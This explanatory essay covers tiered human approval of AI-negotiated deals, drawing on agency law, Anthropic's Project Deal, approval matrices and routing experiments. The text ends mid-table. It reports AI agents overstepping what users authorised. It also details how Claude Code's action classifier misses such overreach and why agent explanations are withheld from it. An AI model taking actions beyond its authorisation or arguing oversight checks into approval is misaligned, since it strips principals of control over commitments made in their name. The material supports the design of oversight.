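# Tiered approval of AI-negotiated deals: which close automatically and which need a human decision

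## Background: AI negotiators and the question of who approves their deals

Under tiered approval, some of the deals an AI system negotiates on someone's behalf take effect at once, while others wait for a person to approve them. Deals are sorted by how large a loss a bad one could cause and how easily the parties could undo it. Companies, stock exchanges and governments have long sorted human decisions in much the same way. AI increases the volume of decisions because one program can bargain quickly with hundreds of counterparties at once, which leaves managers little time to approve each deal.

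A negotiating agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that bargains for a person or an organisation, called the principal. The principal tells it what to buy or sell and within what limits. The agent then makes offers, answers counteroffers and either agrees or walks away. The other party may be a human salesperson or another AI. Businesses already use such agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts, and companies still working out how much authority to give them. The retailer Walmart, for example, uses software to bargain with some of its suppliers. Agents will probably soon haggle for consumers too. Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been consulting law firms before it lets its agents haggle for users,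 to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

An AI negotiation ends with something like "$65 it is". The law determines whether those words commit anyone, which affects what an approval rule can do.

### How a deal comes to bind the principal

Agency law governs people (agents) who act for other people (principals). The standard statement of this law in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines two kinds of authority that let an agent commit a principal.

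An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take the step. Some of this authority is implied, because instructions never cover everything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of a boss who at 3 p.m. hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, says it is urgent, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though two other carriers would have charged $100 and $75. Because the document was urgent and the boss hadn't specified a carrier or a price, the assistant could reasonably think the choice acceptable, so it probably fell within the assistant's authority.

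An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. The resulting deal binds the principal even if the agent had private orders to the contrary. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent close $50,000 orders with one supplier for a year, then privately lowers the agent's limit to $10,000. If the supplier doesn't know about the change, it could well hold the company to the next $50,000 order. Under the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal.

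Desai and Riedl explain that the rule, which can look harsh on principals, keeps agents useful. If principals could disown their agents' bad bargains and keep the good ones, nobody would dare rely on an agent. A limit that only the principal and its agent know about restricts the agent's actual authority but may leave its apparent authority untouched. A firm that wants a person to approve its large deals therefore has to let the other side know that the agent cannot close them alone.

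A principal can also accept a deal after its agent has struck it, which makes the deal binding. This is ratification in the broad sense. The legal doctrine is narrower and concerns deals the agent had no authority to make. The American Law Institute defines it as affirming an earlier act, which then counts as if the agent had had actual authority. The requirements are stricter than for consent given beforehand. Deborah DeMott, the Reporter (chief drafter) of the Institute's Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that a principal may authorise an agent in advance in quite general terms, but to ratify must know all the material facts and assent to the particular act. In one Colorado case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and vanished. The client took $25,000 from a state fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's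 insurer argued that he had thereby ratified the settlement. The court would not infer ratification from the payment alone.

DeMott also describes how a right to ratify can be unfair to the third party, because it works like a financial option. The principal can watch the market and look for a better offer before deciding, while the third party, thinking it has a deal, passes up other chances. Any scheme in which an agent agrees to a deal and a human decides later whether to approve it has some of this imbalance, unless the other side knows that the agreement is provisional.

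Strictly speaking, none of this law covers software. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and a program cannot consent. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, supports DeMott's more recent argument that an AI agent is an instrument its user deploys, not a legal agent. DeMott would still base liability on apparent authority when the instrument departs from its instructions. Mik doubts this approach, because if the AI is a tool, its user is responsible even without the doctrine. Apparent authority also presupposes two separate parties, and a customer dealing with a shop's bot may never think of the bot and the shop that way. The doctrine fits even less well when one AI deals with another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) also treats it as uncertain how the old doctrines will adapt.

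The uncertainty, though, is mostly about how the law assigns responsibility, and less about who pays. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case on the responsibility of those who deploy such systems. It also notes that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it did so.

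A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to answer for the deal personally or lose pay. Desai and Riedl observe that these threats don't deter a program. So the limits on a negotiating agent have to come from the systems around it and from whoever decides which of its deals may close.

### No approvals: Project Deal

The simplest policy is to let every AI-negotiated deal close without human approval. Anthropic tried this with its own staff in December 2025 and published the results in *Project Deal* (April 2026). Each of 69 employees in San Francisco received a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their answers went into the instructions for one Claude agent per person. The agents then traded for a week in a Slack channel that worked like a page of classified ads, without consulting the employees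 during the bargaining or seeking their approval for the deals.

In the run that counted, the AI negotiators struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to swap the goods. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic had also set up a second experiment without telling the participants. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

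The people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

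Human approval might not have caught the worse prices. Participants rated the fairness of finished deals from all four runs and still did not notice when prices were worse. Someone approving a single deal would have had even less to compare it with. This evidence is only suggestive, because rating fairness is a different task from deciding whether to sign, and the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues. To catch bad prices, a human reviewer probably needs outside information about what a good price is.

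The regime gives up human authorship, meaning that a person chose this deal on these terms. One participant's agent bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, chatted about having just moved house. Nobody had decided to buy the second snowboard, and the buyer could not stop the purchase. The mistake was amusing at these prices, but the experiment provides no evidence about deals where such a mistake would be serious. Anthropic says in a footnote that the hands-off design "doesn’t reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world".

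### An approval for every purchase: ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called dots, pay for things once the user has approved each purchase. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase and is limiting the product at first to US subscribers on the Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number that hides the real one from both the agent and the shop. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

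This is closer to shopping than negotiation, since businesses keep control of their prices, but it raises the same question of who approves the deal. OpenAI expects its initial approach to change. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company's plan for users "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods they approve beforehand. In June, Visa, one of the wallet's partners, had outlined a similar system in which users would set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when the agent must ask for approval (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expected most transactions to go back to a human at first, and quoted an invitation to imagine doing that a thousand times.

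Human approval becomes difficult when it has to be repeated a thousand times. Each approval takes a little attention, and people tend to look less carefully as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue. Approval also takes time, during which a price can move or a seller can find another buyer.

Requiring human approval may also make the deals themselves worse. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games with three kinds of AI help, all powered by the same model. An "advisor" proposed a move that the player could accept or change, a "coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "delegate" moved for the player, who could not veto the move. When asked which they would want again, 44% chose the advisor and 19%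 the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate raised the groups' total gains above those of groups playing without AI. The researchers attribute this to players with an advisor repeatedly editing or ignoring good proposals and drifting back to cautious, even-looking swaps.

That result calls for some caution. The gain from the delegate had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 once the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. Players had 60 seconds a turn and the model took about ten of them, which hurt the advisor more than the delegate. The advisor also let people rewrite the offer, whereas a plain approval step allows only yes or no. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human review can only help, since a reviewer can turn down good deals as well as bad ones.

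### Sorting deals into tiers

Tiered approval sorts deals into classes, called tiers, and applies a different approval rule to each. The simplest scheme has two tiers. Deals in the automatic tier bind without prior human review, while deals in the human tier bind only after a person has considered and approved them. Legally, the automatic tier rests on actual authority that the principal grants in advance and in general terms. In the human tier, the principal withholds that authority and decides on each deal with its facts in view. The law on apparent authority implies that this arrangement works reliably only if the counterparty knows about it.

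A deal's approval tier depends on its stakes and its reversibility. Its stakes are how much the principal or others could lose if the deal turns out to be bad. Its reversibility is how much of its effect someone can undo after it binds, at what cost and how quickly. A large purchase can be easy to reverse, as when an expensive machine comes with a free 30-day return. Even a cheap contract can be irreversible if it obliges a firm to hand over a customer list, because the firm can never take the list back.

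A hypothetical firm illustrates the benefit of sorting deals into approval tiers. Its AI agent closes 1,000 deals a month, in three sizes, and its reviewers have a total of 40 hours a month to check them.

| Deals per month | Approximate price of each | Combined value | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $2,000 | $1.8 million | 12% |
| 90 | $40,000 | $3.6 million | 23% |
| 10 | $1 million | $10 million | 65% |

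A person who must approve every deal has 2.4 minutes for each, whether it is a million-dollar contract or a $2,000 order. Without any human approval, the firm spends $15.4 million a month on terms that no human chose. If the 900 small deals close automatically, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each of the other 100, which account for 88% of the money. However, $1.8 million a month then goes through unread, and the firm cannot tell from price alone which of those 900 orders contains a clause it would never have signed.

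## How a deal is assigned to a tier, and how the assignment goes wrong

To catch an unacceptable clause in a small order, the firm needs a router, which is a rule, program or person that examines each deal and assigns it to a tier. Many large organisations sort their employees' deals with a delegation-of-authority matrix, a table showing which role may approve each kind of commitment and up to what amount.

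### A published approval matrix

Interior Health, a public health authority in British Columbia, Canada, has a detailed one in its *Signing Authority* policy (2004, last revised July 2025).

The power to make a deal has three parts. Spending authority is the power to commit money from a department's budget. Contracting authority is the power to bind the organisation to a contract. Payment authority is the power to release money from the organisation's bank accounts. A department manager can commit the department's budget for many purchases, but a contracting office checks that the manager has the necessary approvals and signs the contract, and finance staff send the money. An AI agent that could agree a price, sign the contract and pay would hold all three powers.

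The matrix has a row for each type of commitment, often with a separate line for each range of amounts. The columns show who must approve beforehand, who signs and who may commit the budget. Here are a few simplified rows, with amounts in Canadian dollars.

| Type of commitment | Approves beforehand | Signs the contract | Commits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant, under $50,000 | Director of business operations, plus a vice-president or the chief operating officer | Supply Chain or another contracting office | Department manager |
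| Consultant, $50,000 to $250,000 | Chief financial officer | Supply Chain or another contracting office | A vice-president or the chief operating officer |
| Consultant, over $250,000 | Chief executive | Supply Chain or another contracting office | A vice-president |
| Software, any amount | Vice-president for digital health | Supply Chain | Department manager |
| Property lease over $10 million a year, or extending ten years | Board | Chief financial officer | Chief financial officer |
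| External auditors, any amount | Board | Supply Chain | Controller |

Suppose a manager wants to hire a consultant for $60,000. The consultant rows apply, and the amount falls in the middle range, so the chief financial officer must approve it. If the work concerns digital health, the vice-president for digital health must approve it too. Communications and marketing work needs an extra approval starting at $5,000, so two $6,000 contracts can need different approvals depending on what they buy.

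Some rows have no threshold, the amount at which a deal passes from one tier to the next. The board must approve all debt, including mortgages, and every purchase or sale of land or buildings. It must also approve any property lease that extends ten years, however low the rent.

A threshold usually applies to the total commitment, which a router can't get from the first invoice. Under Idaho State University's *Contract Approval and Execution*, a three-year contract at $5,000 a year has a total value of $15,000, and options to renew count as well. The university also treats a "click" agreement as a contract, which matters for an AI agent that regularly accepts terms on websites.

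Organisations differ on whether the authority needed to sign an amendment depends on the amendment's value or the whole contract's. Suppose a clinic has a $5 million contract with Interior Health, and an amendment adds $90,000 a year. Interior Health compares only the $90,000 with its limits, so a director can commit the money, although a new contract of that size would need the chief financial officer. Royal Roads University's *Signing Authority* (2023) uses the value of the whole contract including the amendment, so the person signing would need authority over more than $5 million. An AI agent that renegotiates existing contracts would have much more freedom under Interior Health's rule.

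Some contracts have no price. The University of Waterloo's *Signing Authority and Approval Policy* (2025) has a separate section for non-monetary contracts, such as data-sharing and non-disclosure agreements. It names who may sign each kind and gives no dollar limits. A router that compared only prices would presumably value these agreements at zero and approve them all automatically.

### Turning the matrix into a procedure

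A program needs an explicit order of steps to assign a deal to a tier, while a person can find the right row in a matrix and notice when two rows apply. The order below is a reasonable one, built from these policies.

1. Look for forbidden terms. If the deal contains one, nobody in the ordinary approval chain may accept it, and the agent has to renegotiate or walk away. Interior Health has a ban of this kind: no one may approve a transaction that benefits themselves or their family.
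2. Look for triggers that send a deal to a human whatever the amount. At the University of Waterloo, any IT project needs the chief information officer. Under Central Health's *Spending Accountability and Delegations* (2021), the chief executive of that Canadian health authority must tell the board about any high-risk or controversial transaction, regardless of value.
3. Compare the total value with the threshold for that type of deal.
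4. Send anything that remains unclear to a human.

The amount is checked third because, if it were checked first, a low-value deal would be approved before its terms had been examined. Staff who use Trinity University's *Contracts Signature Authority Table* similarly look up the contract type and division before opening the matrix of dollar limits.

If the hypothetical firm with 1,000 deals a month set its threshold at $10,000, five of its deals might go as follows.

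| Deal | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 of packaging on the firm's standard terms | Known type, under the threshold | Closes automatically |
| $600 software trial that makes the firm liable without limit | Forbidden term | Agent renegotiates or walks away |
| $1,800 analytics subscription that requires the customer list | Trigger: personal data | Human approval |
| $38,000 of packaging on standard terms | Over the threshold | Human approval |
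| Raw materials for a year at "market price" | No total to compare | Human approval by default |

The default for unclear cases matters more for software than for people, because an employee who can't find the right row will normally ask someone, while a program applies whatever default it was given. Organisations tend to send unclear cases upwards. When an approver at Interior Health is away and has no alternate, the decision passes to the next available manager, and Durham College's *Schedule of Authority Procedure* has the same rule. The University of Waterloo has a general section for contracts over $200,000 that the specific sections don't cover.

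Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a shorter version for AI agents called an approval gate. The gate first blocks any action that matches a deny rule, then approves any that matches an allow rule, and leaves the rest for a human to decide. An action needs a positive reason to go ahead automatically, and a low price isn't one. That is why the packaging in the table closes automatically as a "known type". Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and impact, and note that coarse categories make the gate stop many safe actions, while very fine ones make the rules burdensome to keep up to date.

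The matrices also contain triggers that the router can apply only by interpreting language. Simple code can check whether a contract lasts more than ten years, but it takes judgement to decide whether a transaction is "controversial" or to recognise that a paragraph about "service improvement" hands over customer data.

### How Claude Code sorts actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its designers had to solve a very similar sorting problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which software approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made this setting the default for new sessions on several of its plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

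The system first applies fixed rules, which immediately allow actions that only read or search files and actions the user has chosen to always allow. The rules also allow edits to files inside the current project, because version control records the changes and the user can review them there. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

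The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Its instructions include more than twenty default block rules against actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside the company. The model checks these rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action.

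In Anthropic's tests of both stages, the slower check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. But among 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It found apparent permission and did not check whether that permission covered the specific action. The same mistake is easy to make with deals. A manager who tells an agent to "sort out the packaging supplier" has clearly authorised some action, but probably not a three-year exclusive contract.

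Two details of the design would carry over well to negotiation. First, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside, even on request. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. These actions correspond to the forbidden terms in the procedure above. Second, Anthropic suspends any allow rule so broad that it would let almost any command skip the classifier. Users had written many such rules for convenience. The commercial equivalent would be "accept anything from an approved supplier", which would let the customer-list clause through.

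When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a wrongful block usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Repeated blocks suggest a problem with the task or the agent's approach, which a person is better placed to identify.

A negotiating agent could recover in the same way by asking the supplier to drop the offending clause, but only if the router examines the draft before the agent accepts it. Once the agent has written "deal", its apparent authority may already bind the firm. The count of three also makes sense here, because a supplier whose last three drafts all contained the same forbidden term probably insists on it, and someone at the firm should know that.

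Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode as the default. This is only advice, so the user has to notice that a change is high-stakes.

### The delegation envelope

A classifier is rarely certain that a deal is within the agent's authority, so the router has to determine whether "probably" is enough for automatic approval. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a rule for this. The paper defines a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, because its principal approved the conditions for them in advance.

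An action has to meet four conditions. Applied to a deal, they are roughly these:

- meaning: the deal is what the principal asked for;
- evidence: the agent relied on current and permitted information;
- procedure: the agent followed the prescribed steps;
- authority: the agent may make this kind of commitment.

Where a program can check all four with certainty, the deal is inside the envelope if all four hold. Where it can only estimate, the deal may proceed if

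Pr(meaning ∧ evidence ∧ procedure ∧ authority) ≥ α(R)

The left side is the probability that all four conditions hold, given the information available to the system. R is a score for the action's severity, and α(R) is the confidence required at that severity. Armesto and Kolb specify that α must not fall as R rises, so a more severe deal never requires less confidence than a less severe one.

Requiring a given level of confidence that all four conditions hold together is stricter than requiring it for each condition separately. Suppose a router is 97% sure of each condition. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885. If the firm requires 0.85 for a $2,000 order and 0.95 for a $40,000 one, the small order goes through and the large one goes to a human, although the router is equally confident about both. A router that compared each condition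 separately with 0.95 would have passed both orders.

Armesto and Kolb illustrate the envelope with a business trip. An employee asks an agent to rebook a flight because a supplier has moved a meeting. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the new fare is at most $200 higher and the cabin class stays the same. It must escalate if the trip is international, the increase is above $200 or there may be a visa problem. The agent must also use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old.

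If the agent finds a domestic flight for $140 more in the same cabin, it can place a hold on the fare and draft a message to the traveller. At $195 more, the fare is close to the cap, and Armesto and Kolb would have the agent ask. At $230 more, the agent must escalate, and it must release any hold if nobody approves. An international flight that costs only $40 more also goes to a human, because an international destination triggers escalation at any price. A domestic flight at $150 more in a higher cabin fails the test for acting alone but isn't on the coded list of reasons to escalate. It still needs approval because another line in the specification requires the same cabin "unless approved". Gaps like this are easy to leave in a set of rules, so a procedure needs a default.

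A failed condition needs an approver only when the agent lacks the authority to act. If the $140 fare is 40 minutes old, the evidence condition fails, and the agent should look up the fare again. If the agent doesn't know when the meeting starts, it should ask the traveller. Armesto and Kolb match the remedy to whichever condition is most in doubt, so approvers don't have to answer questions that the agent could settle by checking a database.

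The paper is a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. It also leaves the hardest part, producing a trustworthy probability, to the user. If a router reports 99% confidence on deals of which only 90% meet the conditions, the formula will pass too many of them while appearing strict. The paper acknowledges that such estimates can be badly calibrated. Even a perfect estimate would only cover whether a deal is permitted, not whether it is a good one. An agent in Anthropic's office market made a bad purchase when it bought its user a second copy of his own snowboard, though it may well have stayed within its budget and its instructions.

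### Two kinds of error

A router can make a false pass, where a deal that needed a human closes automatically, or a false escalation, where a human reviews a deal that could safely have closed automatically. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring both at once, because either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a router that escalates every deal never makes a false pass, but it would be impractical to use.

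A false pass can do much more harm than a false escalation. A false escalation takes some minutes of a reviewer's time and delays the deal, and occasionally the other side loses patience and the deal is lost. With a false pass, the firm can lose as much as it has at stake in the deal, and it can't recover the loss if the deal is irreversible.

Pointless requests are also easier to notice than false passes. A reviewer who receives a pointless request knows it at once and can complain, but nobody looks at a false pass until something goes wrong, which may be years later or never. A firm that adjusts its router in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more and more lenient.

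Suppose 10 of the hypothetical firm's 900 small orders a month contain a clause that a human should see. Suppose also that a strict router catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 8% of the other 890, while a lenient router catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| | Strict router | Lenient router |
|---|---|---|
| False escalations per month | 71 | 4 or 5 |
| False passes per month | 1 every two months | 2 |
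| Reviewer's time per deal, including the 100 larger deals | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |

Objectionable clauses are rare, so most of the strict router's warnings are false. About seven in every eight small orders that reach the reviewers are fine. The router is meant to protect the firm from bad $2,000 orders, but reviewing the orders it flags cuts the time reviewers spend on each larger deal, including million-dollar contracts, from 24 minutes to 13.

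In return, the strict router prevents about 18 false passes a year. That is worth at most $36,000 if none would have cost more than the price of the order, but it could be worth far more if one would have disclosed the customer list. So it makes little sense to accept the same error rate for every kind of deal. The firm would do better with a router that escalates deals involving personal data or long commitments more readily than routine purchases such as cardboard boxes.

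### Who should do the classifying

A firm can leave the classification to fixed code, to an independent classifier or to the negotiating agent itself.

Fixed code is the most predictable way to assign a tier. The test "fare increase at most $200" gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, and an auditor can read it. But code only works on facts already entered in a field. If the negotiating agent leaves the renewal options out of the total contract value, the code will compare too low a number with the threshold. The inputs should come from the contract itself wherever possible.

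An independent classifier can interpret the contract's language, but it will make errors like those in Claude Code. Its independence depends on what information it receives. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into approving something. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier became worse at catching actions that overstepped. When it gave the classifier only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest of these but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. For a negotiated deal, this suggests giving the classifier the full draft contract and the principal's instructions, but not the agent's summary of how well it did.

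The negotiating agent has the most information about the deal, including which terms the other side refused to discuss and which concession came suspiciously easily. It can usefully flag these for a human, but letting it decide the tier is risky. The Government of Prince Edward Island's *Delegation of Signing Authority* (2024) calls it a basic principle of expenditure control that two officials take part in every transaction, one to prepare the document and one to authorise it. An agent that negotiates a deal and then decides that the deal needs no approval is doing both jobs.

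These options work best in combination. Code can apply the bans, the thresholds and the triggers that depend on simple facts, while a classifier can search the text for the other triggers. The agent can be allowed to request human review but not to prevent it. That way, an overconfident agent can't lower the level of approval, and an overcautious one only wastes some time.

### A router that relied on self-assessment

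Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a workflow in which the router had little information except other AI agents' reports of their own abilities. The task was to review a contract for software costing $180,000 a year. In each run, one AI model played five roles: an orchestrator that chose the reviewer, three possible reviewers (legal, commercial and generalist) and an approval officer.

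Each reviewer submitted a bid rating its own competence. The orchestrator picked one reviewer and condensed that reviewer's report into a short summary. The approval officer received only the summary, and the template had no space for the reviewer's name or qualifications.

The researchers had put three defects into the contract. It required 90 days' notice to stop a renewal, where company policy allowed at most 60. It capped the supplier's liability at three months, where policy required at least twelve. The third and decisive defect let the supplier's subcontractors handle data in any country with "commercially reasonable safeguards". The clause looked harmless, but company policy restricted data to the European Economic Area, with narrow exceptions. Only the legal reviewer had access to that policy, so the researchers counted a run as misrouted whenever the orchestrator chose anyone else.

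The experiment consisted of 240 runs of the workflow, three for each combination of ten models and eight sets of conditions. The orchestrator misrouted the contract in 149 runs, or 62.1%, with rates ranging from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3. The generalist received 57.1% of the reviews and caught the decisive clause in 35.4% of them. The legal reviewer received 37.9% and caught it in 84.1%. Part of that gap may exist because the models that chose the legal reviewer more often are also better at reading contracts.

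Ma and colleagues had each reviewer examine the contract alone and compared its score with its bid. The generalist's self-rating was almost exactly right on average, so the results don't suggest that it won the work by overstating its ability. The commercial reviewer exaggerated the most and got very little of the work. But the generalist's average covered three defects, and the decision depended on one clause that it had no means of checking. A self-rating that is accurate on average can therefore still send a deal to the wrong place.

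Time pressure had a larger effect. The orchestrator was told that it had an urgent 12-hour deadline, that an earlier deadline had been missed, and that 85% of the budget for specialists was spent. The legal reviewer was told to quote a realistic estimate of several days. Under these standard conditions, the orchestrator misrouted 23 of 30 runs. With a relaxed deadline, it misrouted 6 of 30, and detection of the decisive clause rose by 33 percentage points. Giving the orchestrator a written register of each reviewer's verified abilities helped less, reducing misrouting to 16 of 30.

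The experiment therefore partly tests a conflict between speed and correct routing, since an orchestrator with 12 hours to spare had some reason to avoid a reviewer who wanted several days. Many firms would create the same conflict, because they adopt AI negotiation largely for its speed. The 62.1% figure is not an estimate of how often misrouting happens in real companies, because all 240 runs used the same contract in a setting designed to give the orchestrator a reason to misroute it.

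Errors passed every stage in only 6 of the 240 runs, where the reviewer missed the clause, the summary lost any sign of risk and the approval officer let the contract pass. In 126 runs the reviewer did not fully identify the decisive problem, but the summary still carried some warning. The approval officer was a useful second barrier, though it had little basis for judging the quality of the review, since information about who had done the review reached it in just 9 runs.

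A delegation-of-authority matrix avoids the bidding. Interior Health sends every software purchase to its vice-president for digital health, however confident anyone else feels. The equivalent here would be fixed code that sends any contract with a data clause to the reviewer with access to the data policy. A program can check who has that access without asking anyone to rate themselves.

Ma and colleagues also had AI agents diagnose the failures and redesign the workflow. The redesigned version correctly escalated the contract in all 20 new runs with one model. But the contract was defective in every run, so a router that escalated everything would have scored just as well. A proper test would also include sound contracts, to measure how many the router lets through.

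## Measuring what is at stake in a deal

Price is the easiest measure of stakes, because nearly every purchase has one and simple code can compare it with a threshold. It works well for a $40 box of printer paper, since the buyer can hardly lose more than $40. For many contracts, though, price understates the stakes, because the firm could lose more than it agreed to pay if the deal turns out badly.

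Even the price takes some care to work out. Idaho State University counts a contract's total value, including options to renew. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), guidance from the UK's finance ministry, also requires government departments to include tax and to count the most they could spend if a contract lets them vary how much they buy. Under these rules, a three-year software subscription at $900 a month, with an option to add users that could double the bill, counts as $64,800 before tax.

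Other terms can cost money without appearing in any total. Suppose an agent gets 5% off a $6,000 order of boxes, saving $300, by promising that the firm will buy all its packaging from the same supplier for three years. If the firm spends $400,000 a year on packaging and a rival later offers the same goods for 10% less, the promise costs the firm $40,000 a year. The cost of giving a supplier access to customer data is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the supplier, or a thief, does with the data.

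Some contracts besides data-sharing agreements also matter at a price of zero. HM Treasury treats a procurement as a possible commitment if it binds the government to contract terms, even with no minimum spend. An AI agent may likewise commit its principal by signing a free framework agreement, which sets the terms for future orders.

### An $8,000 contract with unlimited liability

Suppose an agent rents space in a shared warehouse for a firm, at $8,000 a year. The contract runs for three years, then renews for two more unless the firm cancels in time. It also contains an uncapped indemnity, a promise to cover any loss the firm's goods cause the warehouse owner, however large. The goods are battery-powered tools, which can catch fire.

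The hypothetical firm with 1,000 deals a month bans unlimited liability, so its agent would have to renegotiate. A firm without such a ban could estimate the stakes like this:

1. **Price:** $8,000 a year.
2. **Lifetime value:** $40,000 over five years, since someone could easily forget to cancel.
3. **Worst plausible loss:** A fire could destroy the $1.5 million building and $900,000 of other tenants' goods, for which the owner would have to compensate them. The firm's insurance would pay $1 million of this $2.4 million, leaving $1.4 million.

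The stakes are the lifetime value plus the uninsured loss, or $1.44 million, which is 180 times the annual price. If the firm's router compared only the annual price with a $10,000 threshold, the contract would close automatically.

Now suppose the owner agrees to cap the firm's liability at $1 million, which the insurance covers, in return for another $500 a year.

| Version of the contract | Lifetime price | Worst plausible uninsured loss | Stakes |
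|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, $8,000 a year | $40,000 | $1.4 million | $1.44 million |
| Liability capped at $1 million, $8,500 a year | $42,500 | None | $42,500 |

The cap cuts the firm's stakes by 97%, but a router that compared prices would rank the safer contract as the larger one.

The stakes of a deal depend heavily on which losses count as plausible, because almost any contract could ruin a firm through some bizarre accident. A firm could ignore losses with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance during the contract. A serious fire with a 1-in-2,000 chance each year would still count in a five-year contract, because the chance over the full term is about 1 in 400.

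Multiplying the $1.4 million by that probability gives an expected loss of $3,500. This figure is useful for bargaining, since it suggests the cap is worth its extra $2,500, but it is a poor measure of stakes. The firm will lose either nothing or about $1.4 million, and a small firm might not survive the larger loss. The expected loss is also under the $10,000 threshold, so a router that used it would let the contract close automatically.

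Nobody may have estimated the worst possible loss by the time the agent is ready to agree. The safest default is to treat an uncapped promise as above every threshold. HM Treasury's *Delegated Authority Guidance* (2026) sets a separate limit for guarantees and indemnities, requiring British government departments to get approval for those above £3 million that fall outside the normal course of business. An uncapped indemnity has no maximum value to compare with that limit.

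### Size relative to the company: the Hong Kong rules

A loss of $1.4 million is 28% of a year's profit for a company that earns $5 million, and about 0.03% for one that earns $5 billion. A relative measure reflects this difference.

The Hong Kong stock exchange uses relative measures to decide which deals a listed company must announce and which its shareholders must approve. Chapter 14 of its Listing Rules covers "notifiable transactions", such as buying or selling a business. Dorsey's *Guide to Notifiable Transactions*, a law firm's summary, lists five ratios:

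| Ratio | Figure from the deal | Figure for the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Total assets changing hands | Total assets |
| Profits | Profits from those assets | Profits |
| Revenue | Revenue from those assets | Revenue |
| Consideration | Value of the payment | Market value of all its shares |
| Equity capital | New shares issued as payment | Shares that already exist |

The company expresses the deal's figure as a percentage of its own. It must calculate every applicable ratio, and one high ratio is enough to move the deal into a higher class. Charltons' *Responsibilities of HKEX Listco Directors* gives the boundaries between the classes.

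| Class | Size | Do shareholders vote? |
|---|---|---|
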